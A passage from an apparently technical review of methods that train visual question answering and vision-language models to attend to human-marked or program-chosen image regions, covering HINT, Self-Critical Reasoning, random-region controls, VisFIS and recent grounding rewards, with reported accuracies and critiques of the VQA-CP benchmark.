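The best-known experiments use maps from a single dataset. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) collected the maps for *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* by showing crowd workers a blurred image and a question about it. The workers dragged the mouse over parts of the image to sharpen them, and going over a part again sharpened it further. Each map records how much a worker sharpened each part. For one image of a game, the map for "What type is the surface?" covers the floor, while the map for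 "Which game is being played?" covers the player and the racket.

Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task. In the first, workers did not know the answer and typed it in when they had seen enough. They often stopped too soon. When asked how many players were visible, for example, a worker might uncover only two of the three and answer "2". The second version gave workers the correct answer and asked them to sharpen as little of the image as possible while still letting someone else answer the question. The third also showed them the original image.

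To compare the versions, Das and colleagues had other people answer the questions using the partly sharpened images. Accuracy was 75.2% with images from the first version, 78.7% with the second and 71.2% with the third, compared with 80.0% with the original images. They chose the second version, which about 800 workers used to produce maps for 58,475 of the dataset's 248,349 training questions. The maps therefore show what people who already knew the answer thought others would need to see.

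Three workers marked each of 1,374 further questions, which shows how well people agree. Das and colleagues ranked the cells of a 14-by-14 grid by how much each worker had sharpened them and correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.623 between people, but only 0.264 between people and the attention weights of the best model tested. A map that highlights the centre of every image, whatever the question, had a higher correlation with people than the model did, at 0.458. People tend to ask about things in the middle of a picture, so a model can match human maps fairly well without responding to the question.

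### How VQA-CP turns the priors around

The main test for these methods is VQA-CP v2, one of two rearranged datasets that Agrawal and colleagues made. They pooled the training and validation questions of VQA v2 and grouped those that share a question type (the first few words) and an answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group only if they have the same answer, such as "white".

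A program then assigned whole groups to the training set or the test set. Each time it put a group in the test set, it looked for an unassigned group that shared words with the test groups and put it in the training set. It stopped when the test set held about a third of the data. As a result, nearly all the test answers also appear in the training set, but with other types of question.

No group appears in both the training and test sets, so the answers that are right for a question type in training are almost always wrong for it in the test. A program that always gives the most common training answer for the question type scores 32.1% on the ordinary split and 8.8% on VQA-CP v2, where it would score zero if annotators always agreed on the answer. A model can therefore do better on VQA-CP either by using the image more or by avoiding answers that were common in training, and the score alone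 does not distinguish the two.

### HINT

*Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used the human maps to train the Bottom-Up Top-Down (UpDn) model. An object detector finds regions in the image and describes each with a list of numbers. UpDn averages these lists, using attention weights that depend on the question, and combines the average with the question to choose an answer. HINT takes an UpDn model that has already learned from labels and trains it further in four steps.

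First, it turns the human map into a score for each region *k*:

$$s_k = \frac{E_{\text{in}}(k)}{E_{\text{in}}(k) + E_{\text{out}}(k)}$$

*E*<sub>in</sub> is the average value of the map inside the region and *E*<sub>out</sub> is the average outside it. If the averages are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75. A region that people sharpened as much as the rest of the image scores 0.5.

Second, it computes how much each region matters to the model:

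$$\alpha_k = \sum_i \frac{\partial o_{\text{gt}}}{\partial P_{ki}}$$

Here *o*<sub>gt</sub> is the model's score for the correct answer, and *P<sub>ki</sub>* is the *i*-th number that describes region *k*. HINT uses the correct answer even when the model scores another answer higher, because nobody can say which part of an image should support a wrong answer.

Third, it compares the two rankings. The human scores lie between 0 and 1 while the gradients have no fixed range, so only their order is comparable. The fourth step adds the ordinary loss on the answers, *L*<sub>task</sub>:

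$$L_{\text{HINT}} = \sum_{(r',\,r)\in S} \bigl|\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r\bigr| + \lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

The set *S* contains every pair in which people ranked region *r* above *r′* and the model ranked them the other way round. Selvaraju and colleagues set *λ* to 10 for VQA.

Suppose the question is "Did he hit the ball?" and the human scores are 0.9 for the bat, 0.4 for the crowd and 0.2 for the sky. The model's importances are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. It wrongly ranks the crowd and the sky above the bat, which adds the differences in importance, 0.4 and 0.2, to the ranking loss. It ranks the crowd above the sky, as people did, so that pair adds nothing and the total is 0.6. Training lowers this loss by making the answer depend more on the bat and less on the other two regions. The ranking loss would also be zero if every region had the same importance, even zero importance, so training must include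 the answer loss as well.

The table gives the published accuracies in per cent. "Attention supervision" applies the same ranking loss to UpDn's attention weights instead of its gradients. "Adversarial training" is an earlier method that uses no human maps and trains the model against a second one that receives only the question.

| Training | VQA-CP v2, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2, all |
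|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, labels only | 39.49 | 45.21 | 11.96 | 42.98 | 62.85 |
| Attention supervision | 39.37 | 43.02 | 11.89 | 45.00 | 63.24 |
| Adversarial training | 41.17 | 65.49 | 15.48 | 35.48 | 62.75 |
| HINT | 46.73 | 67.27 | 10.61 | 45.88 | 63.38 |

HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP by 7.2 points with maps for 40,554 questions, about 6% of the data. Maps for 1.5% of the data gave a gain of about 5 points. Accuracy on the ordinary test also rose slightly, whereas earlier methods for reducing reliance on language priors had lowered it. Most of the gain on VQA-CP came from yes/no questions, and accuracy on questions about numbers fell. Later experiments with random regions produced similar gains, so these figures alone do not show that the model learned from what people had marked.

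Selvaraju and colleagues also measured grounding more directly, by correlating the model's gradient importances with the human scores on new images. The rank correlation rose from −0.09 before HINT to 0.18 after it, so the training carried over to these images. But 0.18 is still weak for a model trained to reproduce this ranking.

### What crowd workers thought of the explanations

The same paper reports a study of trust, which mostly concerned image captioning. Nobody had collected human attention maps for that task, so Selvaraju and colleagues instead matched existing outlines of objects to words in the captions. HINT raised a standard caption-quality score from 0.90 to 0.92 when training and test images contained different combinations of objects, but lowered it from 1.06 to 1.04 on the ordinary split.

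In the trust study, 42 crowd workers compared heat maps from the original and the HINT-trained captioning models. Both maps explained the same word in the same correct caption, so a difference in accuracy could not influence the choice. The workers gave 1,000 ratings of which model looked more reasonable, and 49.9% favoured HINT while 33.1% favoured the original. In a smaller VQA study with attention maps for 100 questions, 31% of responses favoured HINT and 16.5% favoured the original, which suggests that about half expressed no preference.

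The ratings support the claim that HINT's explanations are more plausible, which is narrower than Selvaraju and colleagues' conclusion that better grounding makes a model more trustworthy. Workers saw explanations only for correct captions, so the study did not test whether the heat maps help people recognise a wrong caption.

### Why supervising attention did not help

Attention supervision used the same human maps and ranking loss as HINT, yet accuracy on VQA-CP stayed at 39.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues call this surprising. One of the two reasons they offer is that attention weights are computed early, so even after training them, later layers can still produce an answer without using the image. A loss on gradients affects every layer between the region and the answer, because the gradient passes through all of them.

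The other reason is that attention weights reflect what the model used less faithfully than gradients do. Selvaraju and colleagues blanked out one region at a time and recorded how much the score of the predicted answer changed. These changes had a correlation of only 0.10 with the attention weights, compared with 0.48 for the gradients, which is still far from perfect.

An earlier experiment had already separated human-like attention from accuracy. Zhang, Niebles and Soto (2018), in *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Visual Grounding from Attention Supervision Mining*, trained attention weights on regions that a program had picked from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people had described parts of images and drawn boxes around objects. The program looked for descriptions that shared at least two nouns or verbs with the question and answer, and for objects named in the question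 or answer. This gave regions for about 700,000 of a million questions without new annotation.

With one model, the supervision raised the correlation between its attention and the human maps from 0.276 to 0.517, while accuracy on VQA v2 went from 62.27% to 62.24%. Zhang and colleagues had reduced the weight of the attention loss as training went on. When they kept it constant, the correlation reached 0.580, close to the agreement between people, but accuracy fell to 60.51%. Two other models also showed a clear rise in correlation, and their accuracy improved by 0.14 points. These were in-distribution tests, so they could not show whether the supervision made the models rely less on language priors.

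### Criticising the wrong answers

HINT checks which regions the correct answer depends on, but it ignores the answer the model gives. *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) shows how this can miss an error. In its example, a model is asked what a man is eating and answers "hot dog", which is common in the training data. The region that most influences this answer contains a banana. The score for "banana" depends on the same region, so an explanation of the correct answer doesn't reveal the error.

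Their method starts with a set *I* of up to six detected objects that are likely to matter. With *S*(*a*, *i*) for the gradient-based influence of object *i* on answer *a*, and *a*\* for the correct answer, the first new loss is

$$L_{\text{infl}} = \min_{i\in I}\;\sum_{j\notin I}\max\bigl(0,\;S(a^*,j)-S(a^*,i)\bigr)$$

It is zero when at least one object in the set influences the correct answer at least as much as every object outside it. This is a looser demand than HINT's, which asks the model to follow the whole human ranking. The object that gives the smallest sum is the key object, *v*\*. The second loss compares answers:

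$$L_{\text{crit}} = \sum_{a\in B} w(a)\bigl(S(a,v^*)-S(a^*,v^*)\bigr)$$

*B* contains up to five wrong answers that the model currently scores higher than the correct one. The weight *w*(*a*) is small for answers that mean nearly the same as the correct one, such as "cow" for "cattle". For example, a model might answer "bedroom" for a picture of a bathroom where the key object is a sink. If the sink's influence is 0.5 on "bedroom" and 0.3 on "bathroom", the loss is 0.2 times the weight. Training then makes the sink count less towards "bedroom" and more towards "bathroom". Wu and Mooney add both losses to the ordinary answer loss.

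They tried three sources for the set of objects. The first was the human attention maps. The second was VQA-X, a dataset in which people justified answers to 32,886 questions in writing. A program extracted the nouns from each justification and selected the detected objects with similar names, so the model never received the sentence. The third source needed no human explanations, because the program took the nouns from the question and its answer.

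The table's last column gives the share of test questions on which the model chose a wrong answer that depended more on the key object than the correct answer did.

| Source of the objects | VQA-CP v2 | VQA v2 | Wrong answer more dependent on key object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn, labels only) | 39.7% | 63.5% | 35.5% |
| Nouns in question and answer | 48.5% | 62.3% | 22.6% |
| Human attention maps | 49.2% | 62.2% | 20.4% |
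| Written human explanations | 49.5% | 62.2% | 19.6% |

The published 49.5% was the best result on VQA-CP at the time. Most of the improvement came from the first loss, since the model reached 47.8% with that loss alone, using the written explanations. Accuracy on the ordinary test fell by more than a point, although Wu and Mooney describe this as not hurting performance. They also report different figures for HINT than Selvaraju and colleagues do. On VQA-CP they give 47.7% instead of 46.7%. On VQA v2 they give 62.5%, which is a point below the model without HINT, while Selvaraju and colleagues found HINT half a point above it.

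The row for nouns in the question and answer is more important for judging the value of human feedback. Choosing objects by these nouns achieved about nine tenths of the gain from the written explanations, using only the ordinary training data. The objects that the program chose this way included only 54% of those chosen from the human maps. Either this method picks out most of what matters in an image, or the exact choice of objects matters little.

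### Programs in place of annotators

Current vision-language models divide an image into small patches and process them together with the words of the question. Researchers still train these models to rely on particular regions, but programs have largely replaced people in choosing those regions. Some programs use boxes that people drew for another purpose, and in other cases a model chooses the regions without any human marks.

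Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025), in *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, returned to attention supervision. Their loss compares the model's attention in each of its *N* layers with a target map:

$$L_{\text{KLAL}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i^{(l)}}$$

*P<sub>i</sub>* is the share of attention that patch *i* should receive, and *Q<sub>i</sub>*<sup>(*l*)</sup> is the share it receives in layer *l* when the model produces the last part of its answer. If the target gives two patches 0.5 each and the model gives them 0.1 each, the loss for that layer is log 5, or about 1.6. The loss falls to about 0.7 if the model gives them 0.25 each, and to zero if the model's attention matches the target.

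For artificial images, such as coloured lines that cross, the program that drew the picture supplies the target. For photographs, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki converted existing point and box annotations into targets. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model, Qwen2.5-VL with seven billion parameters, their loss raised accuracy from 62.6% to 70.2% at counting line crossings, from 53.8% to 62.2% at deciding whether a line connects two points, and from 26.3% to 35.8% at pointing to objects in photographs. On RefCOCO, where the model has to find the object that a phrase describes, accuracy rose from 90.7% to 91.5%.

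These gains are consistent with the failure of attention supervision on VQA-CP, because the tasks differ. In a pointing task, the target map marks the place the model has to name, so it repeats the correct answer in another form. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning shows that this extra information helps. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki also varied the weight of the loss and the layers it applied to, but they did not train a model on meaningless maps.

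### Rewarding attention inside a box

In *Saliency-R1*, the regions enter through reinforcement learning. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, have the model write eight responses to each question, each with its reasoning, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. A response earns reward for a correct answer, for the right format, and for the share of its attribution that falls inside a box:

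$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\text{attribution inside the box}}{\text{attribution over the whole image}}$$

The attribution traces how information passes from the image through the written reasoning to the answer. A response whose reasoning made little use of the relevant region should therefore score low, even if its answer is correct.

Gong and colleagues call the boxes human-annotated, but they took them from the dataset introduced in *Visual CoT* (2024), which did not ask people to mark what mattered for each question. For questions about text in images, a text-recognition program found the words that matched the answer. For other questions, *Visual CoT* reused earlier datasets' boxes around the relevant objects. People may have drawn some of those boxes, but for a different task.

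Adding this alignment reward to the training improved Qwen2.5-VL's average performance across nine benchmarks by 1.5%. A model trained with only the alignment reward, and no reward for correct answers, came within 0.6% of the full method. The share of attribution inside the boxes was 19% for the original model, 25% after training without the alignment reward and 30% after training with it, so more than half of the increase did not require the boxes.

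### Regions that change a model's answer

Jojic, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Don't Just Look, Intervene*, choose regions by testing which ones other models need. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A segmentation model divides the image into objects, about seven on average.
2. An image generator replaces one object with something that should make the correct answer false.
3. A second model, the judge, answers the question about the altered image several times. The drop in how often it gives the correct answer is the object's score.
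4. The program keeps the object with the largest drop and repeats the search, until no further object makes enough difference.
5. It does all this with two judges, keeps only the area on which they agree, and checks that altering this area affects both.

The procedure produced regions for 2,019 of 5,000 questions from NaturalBench, a set of images and questions that are easy for people and hard for models. Jojic and colleagues then trained the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to attend more to these regions. For comparison, they repeated the training with boxes from three models that they had simply asked to mark the relevant area. The first four columns give accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. The last column gives the overlap, from 0 to 1, with regions that the researchers marked by hand on 50 questions.

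| Source of regions | NaturalBench | MMVP | POPE | BLINK | Overlap with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 80.3 | 88.3 | 68.3 | – |
| Visual CoT model | 80.8 | 79.7 | 87.8 | 65.8 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion parameters | 81.0 | 79.3 | 87.8 | 66.7 | 0.38 |
| Molmo2 | 83.0 | 80.0 | 88.0 | 69.2 | 0.63 |
| Altering the image | 85.8 | 80.7 | 88.7 | 70.8 | 0.74 |

This comparison shows that the source of the regions matters, although it includes no random regions. Two of the four sources made the model worse on every benchmark. On NaturalBench, sources whose regions overlap more with human marks also give higher accuracy, which would make sense if the regions' content were responsible. Four sources are too few to establish that, and the best one also supplies exact outlines instead of boxes. The 50 questions also favour that source, because Jojic and colleagues chose only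 questions for which it had found a region.

Two other ways of using the regions produced smaller gains on NaturalBench, of 0.2 and 1.1 points. Gemma 3, a model from another family, improved from 74.3% to 77.8%, so the regions can also help models outside the judges' family.

Jojic and colleagues do not present their regions as a substitute for human judgement about relevance. In their examples, the procedure may mark an object but leave out its shadow when the question is whether the object casts one. For counting questions, it sometimes marks the background, because the image generator can add more objects there. If the judges shared a visual shortcut, the procedure would also mark that shortcut as evidence. A person looking at the region might notice this, but nobody checks the regions during training.

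### Regions named in the model's own reasoning

All these methods use a source outside the model to set in advance where the evidence is. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (Berger, Chechik and Dalal, 2026) uses the model's written reasoning instead. Its method, Self-Saliency, splits the reasoning into steps and keeps those that describe the image. If a step mentions a red car, a separate program for locating objects draws a box around the car. The model earns more reward when its attention during that step falls inside the box. No person has to mark regions or judge which objects are relevant to the question.

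Berger and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL, with eight billion parameters, and tested it on 25 benchmarks. They also trained versions that differed only in where the boxes came from, which makes theirs the most informative controls among these recent methods:

| Training | Mean over 25 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Reward for answers and format only | 63.5 |
| Same, plus attention to a fixed rectangle in the centre | 63.4 |
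| Same, plus attention to objects named in the question | 63.3 |
| Same, plus attention to objects named in the reasoning | 64.3 |

Human marks cluster in the middle of images, while these models attend too much to the edges, so the central rectangle is a control for the effect of moving attention towards the centre. That brought no benefit, so it cannot alone explain the 0.8-point gain. Boxes for objects named in the question did not help either, although Wu and Mooney's similar use of nouns had produced a large gain on VQA-CP. Berger and colleagues also retrained the model with the *Saliency-R1* method, which averaged 63.6. The benefit of that method's boxes almost disappeared on this model and wider set of tests.

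Results varied widely between benchmarks. Self-Saliency scored highest of the seven models compared on nine of the 25 benchmarks, including several on mathematics. On HallusionBench, which tests for hallucinations and visual illusions, it scored 55.7, the lowest of the seven and well below the original model's 63.2.

A model can earn this reward either by attending to the objects it mentions or by mentioning objects it already attends to. To find out which happened, Berger and colleagues ran the same fixed pieces of reasoning through the models from before and after the training. Attention to the named objects had not increased in the two parts of the attention mechanism that the reward measured. Averaged over the whole layer, the share of attention on those objects rose only from 0.612 to 0.621. The model's writing changed much more. Its responses became about a third shorter and referred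 to larger areas of the image. Berger and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly adapted its text to its existing attention.

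## Control experiments on the gains in visual question answering

HINT and Self-Critical Reasoning raised accuracy on VQA-CP by seven to ten points using image regions that people had marked. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated both experiments with irrelevant regions and got the same gains.

### The same gains from meaningless regions

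Shrestha and colleagues took an UpDn model already trained on labels and trained it further with four kinds of region scores. The first kind came from people, through attention maps for HINT and written explanations for Self-Critical Reasoning. The second kind replaced each human score *s* with 1 − *s*, so training pushed the model towards regions people had ignored. The third kind consisted of random scores between 0 and 1 that stayed fixed throughout training. The fourth kind consisted of random scores redrawn on every pass through the data.

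The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. SCR stands for Self-Critical Reasoning.

| Region scores | HINT, VQA-CP test | HINT, VQA-CP training | HINT, VQA v2 | SCR, VQA-CP test | SCR, VQA-CP training | SCR, VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | 40.1 | 84.0 | 64.4 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 64.4 |
| Human | 48.2 | 73.9 | 61.3 | 49.1 | 75.9 | 61.3 |
| Inverted | 48.0 | 71.2 | 60.3 | 49.2 | 75.7 | 59.1 |
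| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 72.0 | 59.5 | 49.1 | 70.0 | 61.4 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 71.9 | 59.4 | 49.2 | 69.6 | 61.5 |

On the VQA-CP test, training with human scores and training with meaningless ones give accuracies within 0.2 points of each other, and both beat training on labels alone by about eight or nine points. Shrestha and colleagues ran Welch's t-tests on the accuracies of 5,000 subsets of the test questions. Every version differed significantly from the original model, but no two versions of the same method differed significantly from each other (all *p* ≥ 0.3). This does not prove that the versions are equally accurate, but any difference between them is small compared with the gain.

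They also measured agreement between models, meaning how often two models were both right or both wrong on the same question. HINT with human maps agreed with the three meaningless versions on 90% to 92% of questions, and with the original model on 84%. The two random versions agreed on 97%. So the human maps had some effect on which questions the model got right, but they had almost no effect on the number it got right.

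### Why forgetting helps on this test

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularization, meaning anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. They argue that the extra loss disturbs the model enough to make it lose some of its language priors, and that almost any disturbance would have this effect. Accuracy on the VQA-CP training set fell by 8 to 14 points in every version, and accuracy on VQA v2, where the priors still hold at test time, fell by 3 to 5 points.

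The second of these drops also explains why the original papers disagreed. Selvaraju and colleagues reported that HINT slightly improved accuracy on VQA v2, while Wu and Mooney reported a loss. According to Shrestha and colleagues, the gain appears when training continues on the whole dataset, but accuracy drops steadily when training continues only on the questions that have human maps, as in the VQA-CP experiments.

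Nearly all the improvement on VQA-CP comes from yes/no questions, for which "no" is the more common answer in the training set and "yes" in the test set. The original model got 41.1% of these questions right, which is worse than chance. HINT got 65.2% with human maps, 67.2% with inverted ones and about 67% with random ones. Accuracy rose only from 12.0% to 13.8% on questions about numbers, which depend heavily on finding the right objects, and from 47.2% to 47.5% on all other questions.

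An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model can read the answer to a yes/no question from the image 20% of the time and guesses otherwise. It has learned to guess "no" nine times out of ten, and 70% of the test answers are "yes". Its guesses are right 34% of the time (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), so its accuracy is

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.34 = 0.47$$

If the model stops using the prior and guesses "yes" and "no" equally often, its accuracy rises by 13 points to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60, even though it uses the image no more than before. On a test where 70% of the answers are "no", the same change would lower its accuracy from 0.73 to 0.60.

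If disturbance is enough, no regions should be needed at all. Shrestha and colleagues tested this with a loss that simply tells the model to give every answer a score of zero:

$$L = \text{BCE}(P, a) + \lambda\,\text{BCE}(P, 0)$$

*P* is the list of the model's scores for all possible answers, *a* is the list of correct scores, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard loss that treats each answer separately. The second term penalizes the model whether it is right or wrong.

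The second term works against a prior because it pushes down hardest on the answers the model favors most. The gradient on an answer's raw score is (*p* − *a*) + *λp*, where (*p* − *a*) comes from the ordinary loss and *λp* from the second term. Suppose the correct answer to a training question is "no", and the model gives "no" a probability of 0.9 and "yes" 0.1. The ordinary loss alone would push "no" up and "yes" down, by 0.1 each. Adding the second term with *λ* = 1 pushes both down, "no" by 0.8 and "yes" by 0.2. This narrows the gap between them, so a little evidence from a new image can then change the answer to "yes".

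The model reached 48.9% on VQA-CP with this term applied to a fixed 1% of the training questions, and 48.2% with it applied to all of them. Accuracy on VQA v2 fell to about 62.5%, a smaller drop than HINT's. So a method with no annotations did as well as the human maps on VQA-CP and better on VQA v2.

Shrestha and colleagues also argue that a properly grounded model should improve on the training set as well as the test set. This argument is less convincing than the random scores. Much of the original 84% came from priors, so a model that relied on the image instead could easily score lower.

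The choice of test made this outcome more likely. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) treats VQA-CP as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Nearly all the methods published on VQA-CP were designed to score well on its test set, where researchers knew that the common training answers would be wrong.

### What the human maps did change

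The human maps did have some benefit. Shrestha and colleagues called a correct answer properly grounded if the region that most influenced it was among the three that people had ranked highest. By this measure, HINT did better with human maps than with meaningless ones, and so did Self-Critical Reasoning with human explanations. But even then, only 29.8% of HINT's correct answers and 19.8% of Self-Critical Reasoning's were properly grounded.

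The rank correlation between the model's region scores and people's follows a similar pattern for HINT. It was 0.01 for the original model, 0.10 after training on human maps, about 0.05 after training on random scores and −0.005 after training on inverted ones. For Self-Critical Reasoning, inverted scores gave a higher correlation (0.058) than human ones (0.034), the opposite of what one would expect. All these figures are computed from gradients, which tracked the effect of blanking out a region only moderately well in Selvaraju and colleagues' own check.

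Two other results, which Shrestha and colleagues do not pursue, suggest that human explanations may have helped in some cases. On VQA v2, HINT lost 3.1 points with human maps and about 5 with random scores. On questions that are neither yes/no nor about numbers, Self-Critical Reasoning scored 48.0% with human explanations and 45.1% with random ones. On yes/no questions, it scored 70.3% with human explanations and 74.7% with random ones, and the two differences cancelled out in the total. Perhaps the human regions helped where the image mattered most, but the paper gives no significance tests for individual question types.

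A random-cue control tests where a particular method's gain came from. For HINT and Self-Critical Reasoning on VQA-CP, it shows that the gain in accuracy did not come from what people had marked. This does not rule out that a better method could use the annotations, so the obvious next step was to look for a method whose gain would disappear when the marks were random.

### A method that needs the right marks

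*VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) requires more than agreement between two heat maps. It adds four losses to the ordinary answer loss. In the formulas, *e* is the annotation, *x<sub>e</sub>* is the input with only the relevant regions kept, *x<sub>u</sub>* is the input with only the irrelevant regions kept, *f* gives the model's answer probabilities, and *ẽ* is the model's attribution. To remove a region, the method replaces the numbers describing that region with −1s.

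- Sufficiency: the model should give the correct answer *y* from the relevant regions alone.

$$L_{\text{suff}} = \text{CrossEnt}\bigl(f(x_e),\,y\bigr)$$

- Uncertainty: with only irrelevant regions to go on, the model should spread its probability evenly over all answers. KL measures how far its output is from that even spread.

$$L_{\text{unc}} = \text{KL}\bigl(\text{Unif},\,f(x_u)\bigr)$$

- Invariance: the attributions on irrelevant regions, *ẽ<sub>u</sub>*, should be zero. This is close to the penalty of Ross and colleagues.

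$$L_{\text{inv}} = \lVert \tilde{e}_u \rVert_1$$

- Alignment: the model's attributions should point the same way as the annotation. This is HINT's aim, with cosine similarity in place of a comparison of rankings.

$$L_{\text{align}} = -\cos(e,\tilde{e})$$

The first two losses depend on the model's answers, so changing only its explanation can't lower them. If the model answers "tennis" with the same confidence after the racket, the player and the court are all removed, the uncertainty loss is high regardless of the heat map.

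They tested the combination, VisFIS, on three datasets. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and the program that drew each scene also supplies the relevant regions. In GQA, a program wrote questions about photographs from lists of the objects in them, so it can also identify the relevant objects. Only the third, VQA-HAT, uses regions that people marked for each question, taken from the maps of Das and colleagues.

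For each dataset, Ying and colleagues made an in-distribution test and an out-of-distribution test in which the balance of questions and answers shifts. They chose their settings on in-distribution data, which avoids tuning a method to the shifted test. On VQA-HAT they left out yes/no and number questions, as *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* had recommended. The table gives accuracy in per cent for UpDn. "Random hiding" is a baseline that uses no annotations and trains the model to answer with random regions missing.

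| Training | CLEVR-XAI, in | CLEVR-XAI, out | GQA, in | GQA, out | VQA-HAT, in | VQA-HAT, out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.37 | 36.80 | 51.82 | 31.80 | 37.53 | 28.76 |
| Random hiding | 71.72 | 39.08 | 51.59 | 31.65 | 37.99 | 29.34 |
| HINT's loss | 71.32 | 37.96 | 51.38 | 31.99 | 36.93 | 27.38 |
| Self-Critical Reasoning's loss | 71.48 | 37.31 | 51.54 | 31.61 | 37.24 | 28.26 |
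| VisFIS | 72.82 | 43.78 | 54.81 | 34.88 | 38.75 | 31.21 |
| VisFIS, random marks | 69.70 | 33.28 | 49.82 | 29.93 | 37.16 | 27.51 |

VisFIS significantly beat the best baseline without annotations on all six tests. With random marks it fell below that baseline on all six, so this time the gain does depend on the content of the marks. HINT and Self-Critical Reasoning showed no such gain once forgetting no longer raised test scores as much. Ying and colleagues also tried three methods from image classification. Only the one by Sahil Singla and colleagues beat the baselines, and only on GQA.

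On the out-of-distribution half of CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS with correct marks beats random hiding by 4.7 points. This is a fairer measure of the annotations' value than its 10.5-point lead over VisFIS with random marks, because random marks harm the model. The corresponding gain over random hiding is 3.2 points on GQA and 1.9 on VQA-HAT. VQA-HAT is the only one of the three datasets marked by people, but it also had the fewest training questions and the noisiest marks. With LXMERT, a stronger model pretrained on images and text, the out-of-distribution gain on CLEVR-XAI shrank to 1.1 points, from 73.8% to 74.8%.

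Ying and colleagues then gave random marks to one loss at a time on CLEVR-XAI and correct marks to the other three. Out-of-distribution accuracy fell from 43.8% to 36.7% with random marks for the sufficiency loss, to 39.6% for alignment and to 41.9% for uncertainty. With random marks for the invariance loss, it was 44.2%, no worse than with correct ones. The invariance loss therefore fails the same control that HINT failed, although the method as a whole passes.

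Random sufficiency marks do harm because they reward guessing from the words of the question. For each question, the same random regions of the image stay hidden throughout training, often including the ones the question is about, and the model still has to produce the right answer.

The result for alignment is more surprising. Used alone, it raised out-of-distribution accuracy by 4.8 points, while HINT's loss, which has the same aim, raised it by 1.2. The two differ in how they compute the attributions and how they compare them with the annotation. Alignment alone worked best with a gradient averaged along a path and taken for the answer the model predicts. HINT's poor results may be due more to those choices than to the human maps.

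Work on current vision-language models has also begun to use random-cue controls. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) trains such models on records of where people looked and includes a condition with shuffled gaze.

### When a plausible explanation means something

HINT was based on the premise that a model will answer better if its attributions resemble people's. Across Ying and colleagues' CLEVR-XAI models, average plausibility had almost no relation to accuracy (a correlation of 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19). VisFIS, the most accurate model, had less plausible attributions than the model trained on labels alone (their rank correlations with the annotations were 0.23 and 0.29, respectively).

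To find the reason, they examined four million individual predictions. For each one, they measured the explanation's plausibility by how well it agreed with the annotation, and its faithfulness with two tests. If an explanation is faithful, keeping only the regions it ranks highest should leave the model's confidence intact, and removing those regions should lower it.

Among the most faithful explanations, higher plausibility was associated with higher accuracy. The model answered correctly about 90% of the time when these explanations were as plausible as possible, and about 12.5% of the time when they were as implausible as possible. Among unfaithful explanations, accuracy was essentially the same regardless of plausibility. The trend also appeared on GQA and VQA-HAT, though it was sometimes weaker.

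Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. Hard questions might lead a model both to use the wrong regions and to answer wrongly. Still, the result gives some support to the idea of correcting explanations, provided the explanations are faithful to begin with, a condition Jacovi and Goldberg would have set. It also helps explain how a loss that improves heat maps can leave accuracy unchanged.

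Ying and colleagues also tested, with less welcome results, whether a developer who has no out-of-distribution data could instead use scores for whether a model is right for the right reasons. They used three scores: the model's accuracy when given only the relevant regions, its confidence when given only the irrelevant ones, and how often its answer stays the same when irrelevant regions are added. They computed these on in-distribution data and tried to predict each model's out-of-distribution accuracy from them, repeatedly fitting the prediction on 90 models and checking it on ten others.

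In-distribution accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with out-of-distribution accuracy. Adding the three scores lowered this to 0.852, and the best of the three had a correlation of only 0.333 on its own. The only addition that helped was the model's average confidence, which doesn't depend on annotations and raised the correlation to 0.907. Ying and colleagues conclude that they cannot recommend these scores as a measure of how well a model will generalize.

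This result could also mean that the scores accurately measure whether a model answers for the right reasons, but that a model can do well on the out-of-distribution tests without them.

### Tests that a model can pass without looking

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, found good evidence for that reading. They begin with a rule for an ideal test, one without shortcuts:

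$$\text{correct answer} \;\rightarrow\; \text{good grounding} \wedge \text{correct reasoning}$$

If the rule holds, every correct answer is well grounded, so accuracy cannot exceed the share of well-grounded answers. But a model can find the right object and still give the wrong answer, so better grounding need not raise accuracy even on an ideal test.

They then sorted the answers on four existing out-of-distribution tests by whether each answer was correct and whether it depended on the relevant objects. They checked this dependence by altering the objects the model received. Two of the tests, GQA-CP-large and VQA-HAT-CP, use splits made by Ying and colleagues. The figures are for UpDn and are percentages of all test questions.

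| Test | Accuracy | Correct, well grounded | Correct, badly grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA-CP-large | 44.6 | 14.9 | 29.7 |
| GQA-OOD | 43.7 | 15.8 | 27.9 |
| VQA-CP v2 | 41.5 | 14.2 | 36.2 |
| VQA-HAT-CP | 40.8 | 11.8 | 33.9 |

(In the last two rows the parts add up to more than the accuracy, because accuracy on these datasets gives partial credit and the sorting does not.)

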